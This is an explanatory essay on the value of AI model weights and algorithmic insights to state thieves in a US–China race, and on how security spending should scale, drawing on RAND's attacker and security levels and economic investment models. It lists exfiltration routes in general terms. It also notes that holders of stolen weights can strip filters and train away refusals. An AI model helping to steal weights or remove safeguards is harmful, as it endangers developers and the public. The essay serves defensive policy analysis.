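# Whether cybersecurity investment can keep pace with the value of AI secrets in a great-power race

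## What are AI secrets, and who would steal them?

AI secrets are the confidential assets that let a company build and run an advanced AI system. The term covers model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, and algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to build. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, hold the most valuable secrets. Both governments treat leadership in AI as a matter of national power, so these companies now have to guard against foreign intelligence services as well as commercial rivals.

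### Model weights

Building a model takes computing power ("compute"), data and algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, divides the work into stages. Developers first gather and clean vast amounts of text, images and other material. They then run it through a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is called a weight. When the network gets an example wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and over billions or trillions of examples the network comes to represent the patterns in the material. This stage, called pre-training, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, developers refine the model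 on chosen examples and reward it for good answers. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training produces a file of numbers called weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), focuses on them because they are the product of every costly step in development. A rival would need the compute, the data and the algorithmic improvements to reproduce the weights, but a thief with a copy needs only enough chips to run the model and a knowledge of its architecture, the layout of the network into which the numbers fit. The thief may even be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the file.

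Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is an example of such a file. According to the company's own description, *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion weights (also known as parameters), stored at about four bits each. Four bits is half a byte, so the weights should take up roughly 1.4 terabytes. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, on the day the download appeared, that its actual size is 1.56 terabytes. That would fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Seven companies were already selling access to the model when he wrote.

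Running the model takes much more hardware than storing the file, but very little compared with training. Eight Nvidia GB300 chips can hold the weights in memory, according to *Kimi K3 is here. Try it now*, an engineering post by the hosting company Baseten. Google Cloud spreads the model over two to four machines because most single machines don't have enough memory for it. In *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the outside software project vLLM reports running the model on 16 GB300 chips on the day of release, producing up to 370 tokens (word fragments) a second for a single user. Moonshot made this easier by publishing the design along with the weights, whereas a thief might have to do some engineering first. Sixteen chips would also serve only a limited number of users. But a buyer can find sixteen chips far more easily than the tens of thousands needed for pre-training, which is why weights are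 worth stealing.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone may download it and run it on their own machines. Customers can use a closed model only through a paid interface, as Leung (2026) explains in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*. They send questions over the internet and receive answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. There is no benefit in guarding a file the public already has, so the weights at issue here are those of closed frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability of their day. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

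### Algorithmic insights

An algorithmic insight is a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. This definition comes from *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that RAND published two years after its work on weights. It covers both the idea and its practical implementation, but excludes weights, raw data and what the whole field already knows. Some insights concern training, while others improve a model after its main training or make it run faster and more cheaply once customers are using it.

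The best-known example is the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models. Earlier language networks typically read a text one word at a time, keeping a running summary as they went. The transformer instead uses a mechanism called attention, which compares each word directly with the others and gives the most influence to those that matter for its meaning. A pronoun can then draw on the noun it stands for, even if the noun is far away. Because the network doesn't have to read the words in order, chips can process a whole passage at once during training, and developers can train much larger networks on much more text. Researchers at Google published the design in 2017, so it is no longer secret, but it shows how small a valuable secret can be. Experts at a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that an idea like this could leak through an overheard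 phone call or a chat at a party.

A training recipe is the combination of methods and settings that a company uses to train its models. It covers how to filter the data, how large to make the network for a given amount of data, how precisely to store numbers during the calculation, and how to keep a long run stable. Some ingredients are public. For example, research published in 2022 showed that many developers would get better results from the same compute by training smaller networks on more data. Other ingredients remain private, and a company with a good recipe can reach a given level of capability with substantially less compute than its competitors. The recipe exists in code, internal documents and the heads of the people who developed it, and a spy can go after any of these.

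A stolen weight file gives the thief a working model immediately, but only that model. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief builds later, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to build them. An amateur might therefore do a lot with stolen weights but have no use for a stolen insight except to sell it.

### Five classes of attacker

Thieves differ enormously in their capabilities, and a defense that stops one may not slow another. RAND therefore sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5.

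| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing in place | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
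| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | The most capable states, on their highest priorities |

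The classes describe operations rather than countries. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5, the top class. So OC5 becomes relevant to an AI company when a government capable of such operations ranks the company's secrets among the few things it wants most.

The budgets also understate what a state can do. They cover the specific operation, and an intelligence service has usually paid for its tools, its trained staff and its stock of undisclosed software flaws long before it picks a target. The marginal cost of one more theft can be quite low. Public figures on the size of these services are patchy. RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a statement by the director of the FBI in 2023 implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. (He was addressing the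 congressional committee that sets the FBI's budget, which is a reason for some caution about the second number.)

OC3 includes both a gang of ten professionals with $1 million and a single unhappy researcher who may have no budget but makes up for it with inside access. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a comparable level of investment, even though the measures only partly overlap.

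### How secrets get out

Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data out of the place where it belongs, and RAND lists 38 methods, in nine categories, that could contribute to the exfiltration of model weights. Some exploit software flaws, either known ones that the victim has not repaired or "zero-days", which the software's maker has not yet found or fixed. Others begin with a stolen password, or with a message that tricks an employee into handing one over. An attacker may defeat the system that checks permissions, or avoid it by finding a less well guarded copy of the data. Insiders can copy material themselves, and outsiders can bribe them, blackmail them or get an agent hired. Attackers can also get in through software, equipment or services from a supplier that the company trusts. Physical attacks range from hiding a device on a desk to an armed break-in, and a well-equipped intelligence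 service can also tap communications or pick up the signals that electronic equipment gives off. A few methods are specific to AI, such as distillation, which trains one model on the answers of another and may not require a break-in. The vast majority of the 38 have real-world precedents. Eight are probably beyond OC1 to OC3 and feasible only for states, and a company that has never faced a hostile state may not have considered them. Extra effort on one route does not make up for neglecting another, so a company with excellent software defences can still lose its weights through a bribed employee.

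### Five levels of protection

To each class of attacker RAND matches a security level, SL1 to SL5, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL1 is for amateurs and SL2 for opportunistic professionals. SL3 is for criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 for the standard operations of leading intelligence services, and SL5 for their top priorities. (A parallel scale, ISL1 to ISL5, applies the same grades to algorithmic insights.)

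Up to SL4, each level is defined as a system that "can likely thwart" the attackers in question, or most of them. For SL5, it is enough that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the highest-priority attacks that the most capable institutions mount. This is a good deal weaker, because a reasonable person need only be able to argue that the system would succeed, and even if they were right, some operations could still get through. SL5 therefore does not mean "safe from China" or "safe from the United States". In 2024, RAND judged that no organisation could yet reach SL5.

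The hedging reflects the evidence behind the levels, which comes from published material on past attacks and interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the strongest attackers. Opinions ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would already be enough to thinking no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses, although the scale is a useful common language for the lower ones. More interviews would be unlikely to settle the disagreement, because most of the evidence is hidden. Many of the national security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

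### Why states want them

The level a company needs depends on how badly others want its secrets, and the United States and China both have reasons to want them badly. Presenting the American intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment to the Senate, Director of National Intelligence Gabbard (2026) named China as the most capable competitor in AI and said that it aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. The Chinese government set that date in 2017, in a national plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation.

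Part of the motive is military. Armed forces have used AI in recent conflicts to help choose targets and speed up decisions, Gabbard told the senators, and it could help in designing weapons. But the rivalry extends beyond the military. The agencies' written assessment called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century", as Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, reads the document as treating AI, quantum computing and advanced chips as the main components of national power. A government that sees AI this way could use a rival's secrets to gain power faster. Algorithmic insights are especially attractive to a country short of hardware, since better methods can partly make up for fewer or weaker chips, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out.

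Gabbard described China and Russia as the most persistent and active cyber threats to American government and private networks. Her statement is one side's account of its rivals, and it did not mention the theft of model weights. It establishes a motive and a capability, but not that a top-priority operation against an AI company is under way.

People who accept all of this still disagree about how much to spend. Some think spending on security must rise with the strategic value of the secrets, and RAND called in 2024 for investment well beyond what companies then seemed likely to make. Others think the secrets will leak however much anyone spends, or that protecting them properly would sacrifice too much speed and openness to be worthwhile.

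## What is a stolen AI secret worth, and for how long?

How much a company should spend on guarding a secret depends partly on the secret's value, which nobody can price well. Stolen weights have no open market, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately avoided putting a figure on the theft of any particular insight. One could roughly estimate a secret's value from the cost of developing it independently, the time it would save a rival, or the damage a rival could do with it. These estimates differ widely, and all of them change as the field advances.

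### The cost of reproducing it

The simplest way to value a model's weights is to estimate the cost of training an equivalent model. Companies rarely publish this cost, but the number of calculations used in training gives a rough estimate. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) took about 500 trillion trillion calculations to train, and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) about 66 trillion trillion. Epoch labels both numbers speculative. It is more confident in its estimate of 3.4 trillion trillion for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on that model's final training run. At the same price per calculation, GPT-5 would have cost about $110 million and Grok 4 about $820 million. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute grows roughly fivefold a year, so the largest runs of 2026 may well have cost more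 than $1 billion.

DeepSeek's figure excludes the research and failed experiments that came before the final run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an outside estimate of around $1.6 billion for the company's total spending on servers, nearly 300 times as much. That total overstates what a thief saves, because the servers produce many models and a thief would still need some servers to run the stolen one. But the thief would save more than DeepSeek's figure, because a rival starting from nothing would have to pay for much more than one successful run.

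A more basic problem is that a secret can be worth far less or far more than it cost to produce. Weights that cost $800 million to produce are worth little to someone who can download a free model nearly as good. But a government that cannot buy enough chips may be unable to reproduce a model at any price, so stolen weights could be worth more to it than they cost to produce. Production cost is an even poorer guide to the value of insights. An idea may have taken one researcher an afternoon or a team two years of dead ends, and the time spent has little to do with how much computing the idea will save.

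### The months of lead

A state in a race may care more about time than money. If so, a secret is worth the months of work it saves, and stolen weights can save at most about as many months as the thief is behind.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measures this distance by giving models the same tests and working out when an American model first did as well as the latest Chinese one. It assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, choosing the values that best fit the test results. The chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and a more able model succeeds more often. In May 2026, this method put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the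 comparison, had about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

How far behind V4 Pro appears depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own published results would put it only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some private ones, which developers could not have tuned their models to. V4 Pro came within about three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three sets of mathematics competition problems, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language.

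Other measurements fall in a similar range. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a Chinese open-weight model from June with earlier American ones. Epoch AI has tracked the gap between open-weight and closed models from any country, using an index that combines many tests into one score.

| Measured by | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models and the American frontier | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
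| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and earlier American models | June 2026 | About 6 months overall, about 4 in cyber tasks |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models and best closed models | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) gave a figure of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6% for June, down from 10–15% over the previous year, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. These are differences in score, which don't convert into months at a fixed rate. When two models both get nearly everything right, a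 small difference in score can mean a large difference in ability.

CAISI and Epoch measure China's lag in months by comparing released models, while a spy might prefer one still in the laboratory. The measured gap also reflects whatever China has already obtained from the United States. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate China's homegrown capabilities, which come from its own chips, talent and data, from those it derives from America through smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers and training on American models' answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee is not neutral, since it is recommending measures against China, but if it is even partly right, the American lead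 would be longer if the extraction stopped. A four-month gap would then be partly a result of weak protection, so it would be a poor guide to the value of stronger protection.

### The harm a rival could do

A model that is slightly better on average may be far more dangerous in one respect. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, beat the leading American models at building the visible parts of websites when it appeared in July, according to a comparison reported in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave a very different picture of its ability to attack computers.

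The two government institutes gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages inside Google's Chrome browser, and asked them to build working attacks. The most serious result is "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never achieved it. The strongest American models managed it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a second test the models had to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. It did complete the whole attack once in ten tries, so the institutes judged it capable of attacking small and weakly defended businesses by itself. (The simulated network had nobody defending it.)

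For a government that wants to break into well-defended systems, the step from 0 to 20 could be worth much more than any average score suggests. A thief might also get more from the weights than a paying customer gets from the same model. The public versions of the American models have outer safeguards, but the institutes tested the models with these switched off to see the most they could do. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the company's filters and try to train away its remaining refusals.

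The harm a thief could do with a stolen model is probably the measure of its value that matters most to governments, and it is the hardest to put in dollars. It depends on what the thief wants, what else the thief can already do, and how well the targets have prepared. A country with excellent hackers may gain less from the model than a country with poor ones. The harm can also increase suddenly, when a model becomes able to finish an attack that earlier models always failed partway through. Most of the harm falls on people outside the company that owns the model, so a company that counts only its own losses will undervalue its weights.

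### What the thief needs besides the secret

A thief can use stolen model weights immediately, but a stolen insight becomes useful only once the thief has trained new models with it, which takes chips, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the difference with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. A rival who had stolen this idea before its publication would have had no new model to run, but could have used it to make each later generation of its language models much more useful.

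The value of an insight depends heavily on who has it. Suppose a technique halves the computing needed for training. A company about to spend $1 billion on computing saves $500 million, and saves again on its next model, while a company about to spend $10 million saves only $5 million. The technique may still matter a lot to the smaller company if it makes a better model affordable. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how laboratories short of computing power can use efficiency to compete with rivals that have more of it, as DeepSeek did with OpenAI.

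The two kinds of secret overlap somewhat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so a capable laboratory might learn from stolen weights as well as run them.

China has plenty of engineers and data, and its main shortage is chips. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, American export controls on chipmaking equipment make it expensive for China to manufacture enough chips, and the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Epoch expects that, for at least the next few years, Chinese developers will still prefer Western chips when they can get them and face higher costs when they can't.

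China's total computing capacity is hard to measure from outside, particularly because official figures omit smuggled chips. Training runs give indirect evidence. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (September 2025) took about 15 trillion trillion calculations, a thirtieth of Grok 4's total, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) took about 4 trillion trillion. These figures show how much computation the companies chose to use on single models, so they indicate only a minimum for China's capacity. The estimates for Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max are also speculative, but a thirtyfold difference is too large to be explained by estimation error alone.

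A shortage of chips does little to prevent China from using stolen weights on a small scale. The sixteen chips that ran Kimi K3 on its release day would be enough to serve a team of intelligence analysts or to search a rival's software for flaws. A thousand such installations would need 16,000 chips, or more if they were slower Chinese chips, and these would quite possibly have to come from the laboratories training China's own models. So the shortage matters most for uses that need many copies of a model at once, such as serving a whole economy or putting thousands of AI agents to work on research.

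### How fast the value decays

A stolen model begins to go out of date immediately. Between 2012 and 2023, according to the estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. That is close to a threefold reduction each year:

Cost of matching the model after *t* years = original cost ÷ 3^*t*

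If the original training run used $1 billion of computing, a rival could match it for about $330 million after one year and $110 million after two. After seven months, the average lag for Chinese models in Epoch's data, the cost would be about $530 million. Any fall in chip prices would lower these costs further.

Meanwhile, new models keep improving. If companies use five times as much computing each year, and each unit of computing becomes three times as effective, the best new model has about fifteen times the "effective compute" of the previous year's best. Year-old weights still work as well as before, but they are far behind the frontier.

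The threefold rate comes from a period before September 2024, when OpenAI introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI's data allow a rough check on whether it still holds. Training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 21 trillion trillion calculations. Training DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 trillion trillion, and the model scored well above GPT-4 on Epoch's index, at 139 against 126. The calculations needed fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year even though the result was better, so they must have fallen faster for an equal result. Threefold looks like a reasonable estimate for those years, and perhaps a low one.

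In a second comparison, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on the same index, just behind Grok 4's 147, and came out four months later using less than 1% as much computing. At the threefold rate, four months of progress would cut the computing needed by a factor of about 1.4, but the gap here is more than 100. The estimate of Grok 4's computing may be far off, xAI may have used its chips wastefully, and a company that follows can learn from what others have published. Still, the comparison suggests that the computing needed to catch up depends at least as much on which company is doing it as on how much time has passed.

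The formula's price of $330 million after a year also implicitly assumes that the rival knows that year's improvements. If the leading companies kept all of them secret and nobody else found them, an outsider would still have to pay about $1 billion. Protecting insights therefore also keeps weights valuable for longer.

### Independent discovery

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, an insight can stop giving an advantage when a better technique replaces it or when somebody else discovers it. They expect some insights to give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

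Independent discovery is likely when many teams are working on the same problem. Suppose, for illustration, that ten rival teams each have an independent 5% chance per month of finding a particular technique. The probability that none of them has found it after six months is 0.95^60, or about 5%. With only two teams, it is 0.95^12, or about 54%. The obvious next step in a crowded area is therefore hard to keep secret for long, while an odd idea that nobody else is pursuing may stay secret for years, especially if rivals don't suspect it exists.

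Rivals also search faster once they know something works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention reasoning models as an idea outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared. A subtle improvement to training, by contrast, may leave no visible sign in the finished product for rivals to follow.

A stolen technique is worth only the time until the thief would have had it anyway. If a country steals an idea it would have found two months later, it gains two months, even if the idea remains in use for a decade.

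### If AI speeds up AI research

This suggests that AI secrets are valuable but lose their value quickly, and that a company might reasonably accept the loss of many of them. The argument weakens if AI begins to speed up AI research. A better model would then help its owner build the next one sooner, so a small lead could grow, and a thief could use a stolen model to do research as well as use it as a product.

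There is now some evidence that this has started. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR's main calculation gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

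These estimates are quite uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear right answers, which may not be a good guide to messier work.

The effect of an acceleration on a secret's value depends on whether the rival accelerates too. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead, with progress measured in months at the old pace. If only the leader doubles its pace, then after a year it has advanced 24 months and the rival 12, so the gap has grown to 19 months. Stealing the leader's weights would then save the rival more than a year and a half of work. If both double their pace, the gap in capability stays the same, but the rival needs only three and a half months to cross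 it. Each month of lead is then worth twice as much, and a stolen model goes out of date twice as quickly.

Public data for 2026 look more like the case in which both sides accelerate. The open-weight models that Epoch AI tracked were four months and eight points behind the frontier. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the frontier after September 2024, eight points would have taken about seven months. The difference could be an accident of when companies released their models, and the figures don't cover models still inside the laboratories. But it fits METR's finding, and it means that the lag in months can shrink while the lead stays as large as ever.

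A thief who wants to speed up research with a stolen model also needs enough chips to run many copies of it and the experiments those copies propose. A country short of computing power would get a smaller research speedup than the original owner, though perhaps still enough to justify the theft.

Anthropic evidently thinks its insights are worth protecting. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. Outside readers therefore have to take much of the case for acceleration on trust.

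## Why should defensive spending rise with the value of the secret?

How much security a company needs depends on who is trying to get past it. If its secrets become more valuable, they may attract better-funded and more skilful thieves, and precautions that worked last year can fail this year even though nobody has weakened them. This is the main argument for spending more on defence as AI advances. Spending might have to rise as fast as the value of the secrets, or a slower rise might be enough, depending on how attackers respond and how much protection each extra dollar buys.

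### A richer prize attracts a stronger thief

The Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Cybersecurity* (2024) predicts that rising stakes will make it increasingly worthwhile to break into an office to steal AI secrets. Its author, a lawyer just back from a hackers' conference, had seen a $20 device that clones staff keycards and a $120 USB stick that can take over a computer in seconds. Thousands of people rob banks successfully each year for far less than the $1 billion that it might soon cost to train a model. The comparison with bank robbery fits states better than ordinary burglars, who would have to find a buyer for stolen model weights before they had any money to spend.

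The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* predicts that unreleased models at American companies will become more attractive targets as China closes the gap. The attacker's effort may also jump suddenly. In RAND's classification, an OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation, so a company whose secrets become one of a government's top targets could face a far stronger attack even if those secrets had become only somewhat more valuable.

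Defences also take longer to build than models. The political scientist Arnold (2025) points out in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure data centres and trustworthy supply chains take years, while models improve within months. *Implications of the AI security gap* says that companies are probably further from reaching SL5, the top level of protection, than from building models that need it. If so, a company has to spend according to what its secrets will be worth in a few years, before it has the revenue or the proof of danger that would make the spending easy to justify.

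The level of protection should depend on how dangerous a model is. Arnold would leave low-risk models unregulated and reserve government-audited data centres, vetted staff and formal state secrecy for the most dangerous ones. Anthropic has accepted a version of this principle. According to its policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company expects to need protection against theft by states, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration" of AI research.

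### How much to spend against a fixed threat

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built the best-known model of how much a firm should spend to protect a piece of information. Let *v* be the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, and *z* the extra amount it spends. One of their two standard formulas is:

Probability of a breach = *v* ÷ (*αz* + 1)^*β*

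Here *α* measures how much protection a dollar buys, and *β*, which is at least 1, measures how steeply the risk falls as spending mounts up. Each extra dollar helps less than the one before, and no finite sum makes the information perfectly safe. Let *L* be the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that somebody attempts one. A firm that cares only about averages should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly a dollar, which happens at:

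*z* = ((*vβαL*)^(1/(*β*+1)) − 1) ÷ *α*

Suppose that an attack is certain, *v* is 0.5, *β* is 1 and *α* is 1 per $100 million. The first $100 million then halves the chance of theft, from 50% to 25%, and halving it again takes another $200 million. The best spending for three sizes of loss is:

| Loss if the secret is stolen | Best spending | Chance of theft | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
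| $1 billion | $124 million | 22% | $224 million |
| $10 billion | $607 million | 7% | $707 million |
| $100 billion | $2.1 billion | 2% | $2.2 billion |

So a loss a hundred times as large justifies about 17 times the spending. The chance of theft falls to a tenth of what it was, but the expected loss still grows tenfold. Even a company that follows the formula perfectly should expect larger losses as its secrets gain value.

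Spending grows slowly because, when *β* = 1, the formula contains the square root of *vαL*. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) gives a similar rule for firms that use AI systems rather than build them. For these firms, the best defensive spending per unit of AI deployed is √(*λθ*) − 1, where *λ* is the size of the loss from a breach and *θ* is the capability of the AI. If *λθ* rises from 4 to 100, the best spending per unit rises from 1 to 9.

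Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, under both of their standard formulas, a firm should never spend more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect with no extra protection. With *β* = 1, the ceiling is 25%. The $124 million in the table is just under 25% of an expected loss of $500 million, while the $2.1 billion is only about 4% of an expected $50 billion.

The 37% ceiling depends on how spending reduces risk, though people sometimes quote it as a law. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson found curves that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions but call for spending up to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition about smoothness pushes the figure close to 100%. In these examples, over the range that matters, each additional dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the one before. Ebel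 and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, cite later proofs that the 37% ceiling holds whenever that percentage never grows. Protection against an intelligence service may well resemble Willemson's examples. Isolating half of a company's network does little to stop a thief who can use the other half, so the final part of the spending may provide most of the protection.

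Gordon and Loeb warned that their model was "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets" or other cases where a loss could be catastrophic. A firm facing ruin would sensibly pay more than the average loss justifies. Gordon and Loeb also assumed no large fixed costs, such as a new building, that a firm must pay before getting any benefit. *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* (Farrow, 2016) describes *L* as the loss to the firm, so the model leaves out harm to anybody else.

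For AI secrets, though, the most important assumption is that the threat stays the same. The table has the same thief attacking the $1 billion secret and the $100 billion one. Suppose instead that thieves work so much harder for the richer prize that each defensive dollar buys only a hundredth as much protection. Then *α* falls to 1 per $10 billion, the best spending rises a hundredfold to $12.4 billion, and the chance of theft stays at 22%. If thieves worked no harder, the same rise in value would call for only 17 times the spending.

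### A contest between thief and company

Hausken (2006), in *Income, interdependence, and substitution effects affecting incentives for security investment*, objected that economists were treating the threat as "fixed and immutable" when attackers and defenders adapt to each other. He modelled security as a contest, using a ratio that economists also apply to lobbying and war. A simple version for theft is:

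Probability of theft = *a* ÷ (*a* + *kd*)

Here *a* is the thief's spending, *d* is the company's, and *k* is the number of dollars a thief needs to offset one dollar of defence. Write *A* for what the secret is worth to the thief and *D* for what the company loses if the theft succeeds. The thief chooses *a* to make the expected gain, minus *a*, as large as possible. The company chooses *d* to make the expected loss, plus *d*, as small as possible. When neither can do better by changing its budget alone, their budgets stand in the same ratio as their stakes, and the formula becomes:

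Probability of theft = *A* ÷ (*A* + *kD*)

The dollar amounts below are invented, and there is no agreed way to measure *k* for a real company, so the table is an illustration and not a forecast.

| Thief's stake | Company's stake | *k* | Thief spends | Company spends | Theft succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | 1 | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | 50% |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | 1 | $25 billion | $25 billion | 50% |
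| $10 billion | $10 billion | 4 | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion | 20% |
| $10 billion | $2.5 billion | 1 | $1.6 billion | $0.4 billion | 80% |

When both stakes rise tenfold, both sides spend ten times as much. The company spends another $22.5 billion, and the chance of theft stays at 50%. But if the company had kept its budget at $2.5 billion, the thief's best response would have been to spend about $13.3 billion, and theft would have succeeded 84% of the time. The extra money is therefore worth spending although it produces no visible improvement, which must make it hard to justify inside a company.

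Raising *k* from 1 to 4 works much better than spending more. The chance of theft falls to 20%, and the company spends $0.9 billion less. Technology that makes each defensive dollar more effective could therefore improve protection even if spending doesn't keep pace with the secret's value.

The last row of the table shows a company that bears only part of the loss. If the theft does $10 billion of harm but only $2.5 billion of it falls on the company, the company rationally spends $0.4 billion, because it is protecting only its own share, and the theft usually succeeds. This is the standard economic case for a government to pay for some of the security or require it.

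In all these examples, the two sides choose their budgets at the same time. A company that visibly commits its money first may be able to deter the thief entirely. With *k* = 4 and $10 billion at stake for each side, $2.5 billion of visible defence is enough, because any amount the thief spends would exceed its expected gain. The company spends more than the $1.6 billion in the table, but its total cost, including expected losses, falls from $3.6 billion to $2.5 billion. With *k* = 1, deterring the thief would cost the full $10 billion, and the company would do better to accept some risk.

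### The price of deterrence

To study deterrence in more detail, Ebel and Mitra added an attacker to Gordon and Loeb's model, borrowing from Cold War work on how to deploy weapons. The attacker makes repeated attempts, which all cost the same and have a chance of success that depends on what the defender has spent. An easy target needs only a few attempts, and a very hard one isn't worth attempting, so attackers spend most on targets in between. As a defender's budget grows from a low level, the attacker at first spends more in reply, then less, and finally gives up. Ebel and Mitra call the budget at which the attacker gives up the "price of deterrence".

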